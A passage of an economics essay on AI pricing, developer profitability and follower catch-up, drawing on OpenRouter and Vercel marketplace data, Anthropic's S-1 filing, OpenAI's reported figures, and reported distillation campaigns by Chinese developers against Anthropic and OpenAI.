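OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Nicolas used its data to compare what customers paid for closed and open-weight models in January and October 2026. The table adds the difference between the two prices. It also gives closed models' share of spending, which for January is calculated from the other figures.

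| Paid use on OpenRouter | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models, price per million tokens | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Open-weight models, price per million tokens | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Ratio of the two prices | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Difference between the two prices | $0.93 | $0.44 |
| Closed models' share of tokens | 68% | 30% |
| Closed models' share of spending | about 90% | 72% |

The October figures resemble the example with easy and hard tasks, in which the leader does 30 percent of the work and earns 72 percent of the money. They support the premise that many customers will pay more for a better model. They do not show how much of the premium is rent, since closed models may also cost more to serve. Serving costs are unlikely to explain the whole premium, though, because estimates cited by Nicolas put Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, at 65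 to 85 percent.

The premium for closed models fell by more than half in dollars, from 93 cents to 44 cents per million tokens. Nicolas concludes that the premium increased because the ratio of closed to open-weight prices rose, but the ratio rose only because open-weight prices fell by a larger percentage. Rent depends on how many dollars a developer keeps on each sale and how much it sells, so the ratio has little to do with it.

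Higher volume more than made up for the smaller premium. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), paid use grew 52-fold between early January and late November, and spending grew 8.4-fold. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending in late November, so spending on them rose roughly sevenfold.

That growth may not continue. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports OpenRouter's measure of price elasticity, which compares growth in use with the fall in price. A value above 1 means total spending rises as prices fall, and a value below 1 means spending falls too. The measure dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the four weeks to mid-November, use rose 39 percent but spending did not grow. The measure can't separate the effect of lower prices from other reasons to use more tokens,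 such as better agents (programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a long task).

Changes in average prices also reflect what people buy. Agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 19 percent in December 2025 to 79 percent in November 2026. Agents repeatedly send the same material to the model, and developers charge much less for input that the system has recently processed and stored. The average output token costs 28 times as much as a stored input token. The average price can therefore fall sharply without any developer changing its price list. Likewise, Vercel found that the average price per token on its gateway fell 13.6 percent in July, but would have stayed about level if customers had kept using the same mix of models as in June.

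List prices avoid this problem, but they leave the trend uncertain. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that the typical closed model cost 5.6 times as much as an open-weight one. It found no measurable change in that ratio since 2023, but its margin of error ranges from a yearly fall of almost a quarter to a yearly rise of more than four-fifths.

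Price changes fit the theory better. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) recorded the list prices of 421 models daily from late August to mid-November. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6 percent of the closed ones. Hosts of an open-weight model can undercut each other, while a closed model usually has one seller. Closed developers more often lower the price of a given capability by releasing a new model.

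### Spending through Vercel's gateway

Vercel's figures show the same gap between usage and spending. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56 percent of the tokens on Vercel's AI gateway in August but accounted for only 14 percent of estimated spending. Closed models therefore cost about 7.8 times as much per token. Vercel values every request at the model developer's list price, so its spending figures ignore discounts.

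But open-weight models' share of spending is rising. It stayed below 4 percent from April to June, then rose to 8.6 percent in July and 14 percent in August. Nearly all of July's growth came from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's. Vercel describes the Moonshot and Z.ai models as the first open-weight models to take on a meaningful share of the work that closed models used to do. DeepSeek had taken a lot of low-priced work without reducing the leaders' share of spending much. The better models from Moonshot and Z.ai did reduce it, which is how rents should shrink as followers catch up.

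### Who buys through a marketplace

Customers of OpenRouter and Vercel are not typical buyers of AI. OpenRouter's paid figures leave out subscriptions, direct purchases from developers, and customers who use their own API keys. A company that has settled on one developer's models can buy directly from that developer. Marketplaces are most useful to programmers who want to compare models or combine several, often to save money. The blog post *model release exhaustion* estimates that in August the average token on OpenRouter came from a model about 23 percent behind the frontier on an index of test scores.

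OpenRouter is also small compared with the developers' own sales. Sacra estimates that in July OpenRouter was earning $140 million a year from a fee of about 5 percent, which implies that customers were spending around $2.8 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Nicolas reports that Anthropic and OpenAI received 86 percent of business spending on AI, up from 67 percent a year earlier. By contrast, closed models' share of spending on OpenRouter fell. Marketplace data therefore probably exaggerate how much business the leaders have lost to open-weight models. They may also exaggerate what a typical customer pays per token, since they leave out subscribers and large companies that negotiate discounts.

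The premium for closed models is nevertheless more convincing on a marketplace than elsewhere, because customers there can easily leave. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, so switching costs can't explain why people pay more. Claude Fable 5 was an unusual test because export controls made it unavailable for three weeks, until July 1. Its daily use soon returned to almost exactly the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it. A month later, when Anthropic offered Opus 5 at half the price, nine in ten of the teams using Fable 5 cut back on it.

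## Whether a short lead pays for the model

The second premise of the argument about leads is that rents repay investment in better models and motivate it. Company accounts are evidence mainly about repayment. Whether today's models earn back their cost depends partly on the accounting method.

### Accounts by year and by model

Companies normally report results by year or quarter, subtracting what they spent in that period from what they earned. An AI developer earns its income from models it has already built, but most of its research spending goes towards models it will sell later. Its annual accounts therefore subtract the cost of the next model from the profit on the current one.

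Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested treating each model as a separate business with its own cost and income. According to *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), both Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman hold that each model earns back its development cost. The company still loses money because the next model costs so much more.

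A hypothetical developer spends $1 billion on its first model, $5 billion on its second, and $25 billion each on its third and fourth. Each model goes on sale the year after the developer pays for it, stays on sale for one year, and earns twice its development cost after subtracting serving costs.

| Year | Earned on the present model | Spent on the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
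| 1 | $0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $5 billion | −$3 billion |
| 3 | $10 billion | $25 billion | −$15 billion |
| 4 | $50 billion | $25 billion | +$25 billion |

Every model doubles the company's money, yet the losses grow each year until spending levels off.

More generally, suppose the present model cost *F* and earns *m* × *F*, while the company spends *g* × *F* on the next model. The profit on the present model is (*m* − 1) × *F*, and the company's result for the year is (*m* − *g*) × *F*. The model pays for itself if *m* is greater than 1, but the company makes a loss if *g* is greater than *m*. A company can therefore make an annual loss even when its models are profitable. But if its research spending is still rising (*g* is greater than 1), it can make an annual profit only if its present model earns more than it cost.

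### Where accounts by model mislead

Profit figures for individual models are easy to inflate because someone has to decide which costs belong to which model. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on a new training method and uses it in three models, each of which costs another $1 billion to train and earns $2.5 billion. Together the models make a profit of $1.5 billion. If the developer charges the full cost of the method to the first model, that model loses $1.5 billion and the other two make $1.5 billion each. If it leaves that cost out because the method belongs to no single model, the total profit appears to be $4.5 billion, three times the true figure.

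Failed projects can also leave a developer with a loss even when the model it releases is profitable. If a developer starts four projects at $1 billion each and releases only one, which earns $3 billion, that model earns three times its cost but the company loses $1 billion.

A model replaced before it repays its cost counts as a loss, but the effect on the developer depends on who replaced it. If a rival did, the developer loses the income. If the developer replaced it with a better model of its own, most of the customers probably moved to the new one, and the loss on the old model is partly the cost of having those customers.

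Part of what a developer spends on its next model is the cost of keeping its present customers. Treating models as separate businesses also obscures this, because it suggests that the company could stop after any of them and keep the profit. Suppose a developer earns $3 billion a quarter above serving costs and spends $3.5 billion on research. If it ended all research, it would make $3 billion in the next quarter. But if customers then left for newer models and its income halved every quarter, it would make only about $6 billion in total before the business disappeared.

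### The economics of GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues tested Altman and Amodei's claim on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. Financial figures were available only for OpenAI as a whole, so the team examined everything the company sold in those four months, including older models. They published their estimates in January 2026 and revised them in March.

OpenAI's revenue was a little over $1 billion in July and about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. If revenue grew steadily in between, OpenAI took in about $6 billion while GPT-5 was its main model.

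The largest cost was the computing power to serve users. OpenAI reportedly kept 33 percent of its 2025 revenue after paying for this, which implies it spent about $8.8 billion. Sevilla and colleagues assigned about $4 billion of that to the GPT-5 period, in proportion to revenue. That left a gross profit of roughly $2 billion, or a gross margin of about 30 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 25 to 45 percent. Software companies more often have gross margins of 60 to 80 percent.

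Next they subtracted about $1 billion for staff, $500 million for sales and marketing, and $200 million for offices, lawyers and administration. To get the staff figure, they assumed that 40 percent of staff pay went towards running models and the rest towards research. After these costs, OpenAI had an operating margin of about −5 percent before research, with an interval of −30 to 10 percent. It had also agreed to give Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue, which probably turned a result near zero into a clear loss.

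These figures exclude the cost of developing GPT-5. OpenAI spent around $15 billion on research and development in 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues found no clear way to attribute part of it to a single model. As an illustration, they counted only the R&D spending in the four months between the release of OpenAI's o3 model in April and the launch of GPT-5, which was about $5 billion. The $2 billion gross profit covered 40 percent of that. Even at a gross margin of 45 percent, the top of their interval, the profit would have covered only a little more than half.

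The $5 billion leaves out earlier research that GPT-5 depended on, which makes the model's finances look better than they were, but includes work on other products and later models, which makes them look worse. It is therefore not really an estimate of what GPT-5 cost, and the comparison is best read as a rough test of whether income in one period covers research spending from the period before. OpenAI fell so far short that moderate errors would not change the answer. At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months as the main model to bring in $5 billion, but it was the main model for only four months.

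Competition seems to have shortened GPT-5's useful life. Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three months. They compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses value very quickly, so the owner has to earn back the investment before a rival or a successor makes it obsolete. They do not conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, since it attracted customers and helped OpenAI raise money, and the research behind it probably contributed to later models.

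### Anthropic's registration statement

Much better evidence became available in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, contained accounts up to June. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, extended them to September.

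*Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) reports that revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. In 2026, it was $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third.

The most useful measure of profit here is the operating result, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including salaries, research and training. By this measure, Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, made $974 million in the second, and lost $567 million in the third. Its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year received more attention but is a poor measure of how the business performed. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's explanation that $72.4 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment for the company's rising value.

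In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) attributes the third-quarter loss to two items. One was a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, which was unrelated to models. The other was $5 billion of computing power that Anthropic rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. The loss would have disappeared if that capacity had cost 12 percent less. Some of the economic rent from a popular model therefore went to the owners of scarce chips.

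Anthropic does much better than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's rule of thumb. Its second-quarter revenue covered the costs of serving customers and running the company, as well as that quarter's research on later models. It would also have covered the previous quarter's research, which almost certainly cost less, since total operating costs rose from about $6.4 billion in the first quarter to $10.6 billion in the second. The same was true in the third quarter, leaving out the donation charge. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's models of mid-2026 were earning back the cost of the recent research behind them. It doesn't show that the company had recovered all its earlier spending, including the spending behind its $2.1 billion operating loss in the first half of 2025.

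Lorica (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO* that Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, including training, in early 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. This spending therefore fell from about two and a half times revenue to 48 percent of it. The ratio can't show how much of the improvement came from serving customers more cheaply and how much from revenue growing faster than training costs.

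### Why estimates of the gross margin differ

Nicolas cites estimates of Anthropic's gross margin that range from 65 to 85 percent. Palazzolo's title, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, also gives the top figure. The same accounts can support such different figures, mainly because a developer can use the same chips to serve customers and to do research.

Suppose computing takes 48 percent of revenue, as in the second quarter, and a share *x* of it goes to serving customers. If that is the only serving cost, the gross margin is

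1 − 0.48*x*.

The margin is 85 percent if about 31 percent of the computing goes to serving customers, 65 percent if about 73 percent does, and still 52 percent if all of it does. An analyst who knows the total bill but not the split could defend any figure in that range.

Other choices also affect the gross margin. OpenAI used 40 to 50 percent of its serving capacity in 2025 for free users. Sevilla and colleagues count this as a serving cost. Counting it as marketing instead would raise their estimate of OpenAI's gross margin for the GPT-5 period from about 30 percent to 60 percent or more. Anthropic made 48 percent of its first-half sales through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its margin also depends on the accounting for any fees they keep. The date matters too. In December 2025, Anthropic was still projecting a gross margin of only about 40 percent.

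Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million whichever gross margin is correct. With second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, a gross margin of 85 percent leaves $9.8 billion for research and everything else, and one of 65 percent leaves $7.5 billion. Since the operating profit is the same, a higher gross margin only means that Anthropic spent more on research and other overheads. The margin does affect how far prices could fall before each sale lost money. A company with an 85 percent margin has more room to cut prices, and more income that a good imitation could take away.

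### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI has not filed public accounts, but reporters have seen some of the figures it gives investors. According to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the third quarter to $10 billion, and its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Including $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which the adjusted figure leaves out, the loss was $13.5 billion.

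Anthropic also publishes an adjusted result that excludes share-based pay and the donation charges. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives adjusted margins of 19 percent for the second quarter and 15 percent for the third. The dollar amounts for Anthropic below are calculated from those margins, and OpenAI's second-quarter revenue is calculated from its loss.

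| 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$2.2 billion | 19% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $17.0 billion | +$2.5 billion | 15% |
| OpenAI, second quarter | $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion | −150% |
| OpenAI, third quarter | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | −109% |

OpenAI's losses include research on later models, so they do not by themselves prove that its models fail to repay their cost. But the rule of thumb is discouraging here too. If OpenAI still had the 33 percent gross margin reported for 2025, it made a gross profit of $3.3 billion in the third quarter. Its research cost an average of $3.75 billion a quarter in 2025 and has probably cost more since. OpenAI would need a considerably higher gross margin than it had in 2025 to cover its recent research.

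Both companies are at the frontier, so a capability lead can't explain the whole difference between them. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses that pay for what they use. OpenAI serves a very large number of people for free, though its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that businesses now provide more than half of its revenue. How much a lead earns depends heavily on who uses the model and whether they pay.

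### The share of revenue from recent models

A figure from Anthropic's filing seems to show directly how much its income depends on staying ahead. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, writes that more than 80 percent of current revenue comes from models six months old or younger. Lorica, discussing the same filing, gives the same share but specifies that it is of third-quarter revenue and covers models Anthropic released in the six months before September.

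The figure confirms that a model has to earn most of its money quickly. Lorica concludes that Anthropic can't easily slow its research without giving competitors an opening.

The 80 percent figure measures how quickly customers take up Anthropic's new models. They might switch because the new model is better than Anthropic's old one, whatever its rivals are selling, so the figure does not show that 80 percent of revenue would disappear if Anthropic lost its lead. A developer that was always a year behind the frontier but replaced all its models every six months would earn 100 percent of its revenue from recent models.

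Growth also explains much of the 80 percent figure. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17.0 billion in the third. If every first-quarter customer had kept paying the same amount for the same models, and all the additional revenue had come from models released later, those newer models would still have earned 72 percent of third-quarter revenue. Data from Vercel's gateway show that many customers did switch, but the figure would be high even if few had.

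*Anthropic* (2026), a June report by the data company PitchBook, argues that Anthropic depends less on its lead than on its place in customers' work. It estimates that leads on benchmarks have a half-life of six to twelve months, but argues that switching costs do not fade in the same way. Its main example is Claude Code, a coding tool that many companies have built into their systems for testing and releasing software. If PitchBook is right, a good part of Anthropic's income would continue for a while after it lost its lead. Testing this would require a period when Anthropic kept releasing models that were not clearly the best.

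### When a developer falls behind

The third quarter of 2026 comes close to such a test. Mowshowitz believes that the practical quality of Anthropic's models declined for a time relative to its rivals'. Many users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and Fable had problems with data retention. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, while OpenAI's rose to nearly 50 percent. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes OpenAI's faster growth to demand for its newer models and business products.

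This fits the idea that revenue follows relative quality, but the effect looks modest. Anthropic still added $5.4 billion in quarterly revenue, compared with about $3.3 billion for OpenAI. Growth of 144 percent a quarter could not have lasted long anyway, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that demand is weak in the summer. He also lists OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra among Anthropic's troubles, but it went on sale only in September, so it can explain little of the quarter's results.

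Competition affected prices. Nolan reports that price reductions on new versions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about $6 billion, so they reduced the increase by roughly a tenth. Forlini reports that OpenAI had drawn software engineers to its models with a series of price cuts.

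OpenAI had its own difficulties later in the autumn. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company closed November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what it had hoped for. Annualised revenue is a projection of a full year's income from recent sales. People inside the company largely blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model in mid-November, so it can't explain why revenue was already flat in October. A general fall in prices may have contributed, since total spending on OpenRouter had also stopped growing by mid-November.

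In both cases, the developer's growth slowed or stopped, but its revenue did not fall. But neither company was far behind, and neither episode lasted long. A developer that stayed six months behind the frontier could do much worse. Even flat revenue is a serious problem for a company that has promised to spend far more in future.

### Past models and the bet on future ones

Anthropic's November amendment put its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That is well above the outside estimate of $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments.

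Rijo describes the $895.4 billion as spending over about two decades. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion a year. If Anthropic kept earning $2.08 for every dollar of computing, it would need revenue of $93 billion a year to support that spending, or 1.4 times its third-quarter rate. One more quarter of growth like the third would get it there. If the payments fell within ten years instead, it would need $186 billion a year, or 2.7 times that rate. These figures are rough because the payments will not be even and Anthropic may well sign more contracts. But they suggest that the commitments are less extravagant than they look beside a single year's revenue, as long as the company keeps growing and each dollar of computing keeps earning as much.

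Cheap imitation threatens the second condition. Suppose competition lowered prices so that Anthropic earned $1.50 per dollar of computing instead of $2.08. On $45 billion of computing a year, revenue would fall by 28 percent, from $93 billion to $67 billion. The amount left for salaries and all other costs would fall by more than half, from $48 billion to $22 billion. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, notes that about 80 percent of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, so lower token prices would soon reduce Anthropic's income. Many large customers can also cut their spending at any time, while Anthropic would find it hard to get out of many of its own contracts.

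The models that Anthropic sold in mid-2026 could repay their cost without showing that its larger investment in new contracts is sound, though their earnings may make investors more willing to fund it. Those models recovered research costs from when the company was much smaller. The new contracts will pay off only if later models earn several times as much, and Anthropic warned in its filing that it does not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates.

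Because of these commitments, losing rents to imitators would affect a developer's investment mainly when it was due to sign its next chip contract. Until then, it has to pay for the chips it has already signed for, even if a follower copies its best model next month, so it has little to gain from leaving them idle. It could shift them from research to serving customers, or lease them out, but it would probably keep training models for some time.

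## How followers catch up and how quickly

A developer that trails the frontier can catch up by inventing better methods than the leader's, by working out how the leader built its model and doing the same, or by training its own model on the leader's outputs. The last two are imitation, and they shorten the leader's lead only if they bring the follower to market sooner than its own efforts would have.

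Most followers start with far fewer chips than the leaders. In its April 2026 essay on whether followers can keep up, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. OpenAI spent even more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

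A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power has to make it go further. It gains ground only from methods that help it more than they help the leader, because a trick that makes both of them four times as efficient leaves a tenfold gap at tenfold. Let *G* be the gap in computing power, *s* the extra efficiency that the follower gains relative to the leader, and *k* the factor by which each developer's effective computing power grows in a year. If capability depends only on effective computing power, the follower's lag in years is

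log(*G* / *s*) / log(*k*).

If *G* and *k* are both 10, a follower with no efficiency advantage reaches the leader's current level in a year. If imitation lets the follower get four times as much from its chips, the lag falls to about five months. The growth rate is hypothetical, but the formula shows how a saving too small to close the gap can still cut the lag by more than half.

### Inventing better methods

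Epoch AI thinks only one of the three routes, independent innovation, gives a follower a chance of overtaking the leader. This route also saves the least, because the follower has to pay for its own research, including the failures.

A shortage of chips can encourage invention. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a way to train a model by trial and error with less computing power. A small developer can also risk trying an unusual design, since a failed training run costs it much less than it would cost OpenAI.

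Testing ideas takes chips, and the leaders have more of them, so they can run more tests. They can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI produced the transformer, the first reasoning models and the research on how performance improves with scale. Some inventions, including the transformer, save more computing power in larger training runs, which favours whoever has the most chips. Epoch AI therefore expects the leaders to innovate faster than the followers.

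Followers do innovate, though. According to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model mainly to an original design, citing a new training algorithm and new ways for the model to pass information between its layers. A developer can't copy such features from another model's answers, because the answers don't reveal how the model works inside. That supports Moonshot's claim to have done real research, but not its claim that the research accounts for most of the improvement.

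### Reproducing the leader's methods

Followers learn about a leader's methods from its announcements, papers, and former employees, and from gossip. Toner told the Senate that a valuable secret about how to design or train a model may fit in a single sentence. Knowing it can spare a follower many failed experiments.

Epoch AI gives the example of RoseTTAFold, an imitation of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team released it in 2021. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its exact architecture or training methods. It finished within seven months and used roughly half the computing power. RoseTTAFold scored 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2.

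Competitors imitated OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, even faster. DeepSeek released a rival, R1, about four months after the o1 preview. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so these intervals understate its research lead.

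A follower still has to turn what it learns into a working model. Even if it understood a new method on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would move further ahead in that time. It usually also has to run experiments to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so what they learn from others has not replaced most of their research.

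Leaders also learn from followers by reading their papers and hiring their staff, which reduces the relative advantage in the formula above. Epoch AI therefore doubts that reproducing methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Reproducing methods also cannot by itself put a follower ahead, since a follower can only reproduce what the leader has already done.

### Training on the leader's outputs

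Distillation saves the cost of producing good training examples. After training a model on a large body of text, developers usually fine-tune it on worked solutions to problems. They can pay experts to write these solutions or collect them from a stronger model. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes Western developers as distilling from people, through data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. Zyphra, like Chinese developers, prefers to distil from models because it is much cheaper and gives about the same quality.

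DeepSeek used R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, showing how much a student model can gain. The training needed only 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. A model's active parameters are those it uses to process each token.

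| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student model kept 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 percent of its score on GPQA. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the computing power needed to reach a given score by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH, but only severalfold on GPQA. A follower therefore needs far less computing power to copy a narrow skill than to copy broad ability.

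Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing power needed for broad ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Part of its evidence comes from Olmo 3, an open model built partly by distillation, which outperformed other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Other techniques contributed to that result, so it is an upper limit on distillation's effect. OpenAI's mini models, which are distilled from its main models, also perform nearly as well as those models on some tests. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time.

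Distilled examples don't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The student model has to learn from its own attempts, which take a great deal of computing power to generate. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* attributes the largest gains in capability to reinforcement learning. Examples from a stronger model give the student a better start, but DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 without them, a less efficient method that still worked.

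A follower must also pay for enough computing capacity to serve its customers. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Distillation rarely puts the student model ahead of its teacher, because the teacher has to exist first. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, describes an exception in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than its larger Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from Opus. But Anthropic controlled both models, so it had access that no outside follower has.

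### The distillation campaigns

The most detailed public evidence comes from the companies whose models others have copied. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, all in breach of its terms of use. Most of the exchanges involved programming, using software tools and long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

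Later reports described more campaigns. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators linked to Alibaba. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified these counts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first seen in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models.

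Lambert estimates that the exchanges by MiniMax and Moonshot amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. The comparable set of worked examples for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, so he thinks this much data could noticeably improve a model. Even at $40 per million tokens, the list price of output from Anthropic's Fable, 400 billion tokens would cost only $16 million. Developers would also need to research which answers help, because answers from a strong teacher sometimes make the student worse.

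He thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to have had any real effect. Its 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth of the number of examples it had used to train Qwen models on R1's outputs.

The US government takes a much stronger view. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that it significantly reduced the time and money they needed to train a frontier model.

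The public advisory does not estimate how many months or dollars distillation saved. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central, but a company can collect a lot of data without depending on it.

Some details are also hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September. The original R1 appeared in January 2025, before any of the Claude models listed. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant those updates, but the period they give would still be wrong.

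They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably contributed nothing to K3 because it came out too late, as he explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Fable 5 went on sale on June 9 and was then unavailable for about three weeks, so customers could use it for only about two and a half weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3. That might have been long enough to do a last round of fine-tuning, but not to shape most of the training.

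### How much the campaigns matter

Toner told the Senate that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they follow so quickly. Lambert also considers distillation helpful but not crucial, and doubts that anyone could easily measure how many months it saves. He says it matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. The strongest model also isn't always the best one to distill from, so a follower cut off from the newest Claude or GPT model might lose little by using an open one.

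*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* calls the effect "oversold" and argues that Chinese companies could pay domestic experts for data instead. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers most, because large technology companies such as ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

Other critics object to the accusation itself. Fudan University (2026) complains that American companies have recast distillation, a widely accepted technique, as intellectual property theft and a threat to national security. American companies do distill each other's models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* quotes Elon Musk's admission in court that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and adds that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models derive in large part from Chinese open-weight ones.

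Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret the campaigns because it supports limits on chip exports to China. Its February announcement argued that rapid Chinese progress does not show that those limits have failed, since the progress depends partly on American models. Moonshot has the opposite interest in presenting K3 as its own work, and Zyphra uses the technique itself. But *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published evidence of campaigns. There is good evidence that the campaigns took place, but their effect on the lag is still largely a matter of judgement.

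Chinese developers released no flagship models for about three months after K3, while Anthropic was tightening its defences against distillation. According to 佘, many people took the gap as an admission that Chinese developers depended on copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, which 佘 considers a clear counterexample. Neither conclusion is safe, because three months is not a long wait for a flagship model and Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on data collected earlier.

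### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, usually by counting the time from when a closed model first reached a certain score to when an open-weight model did.

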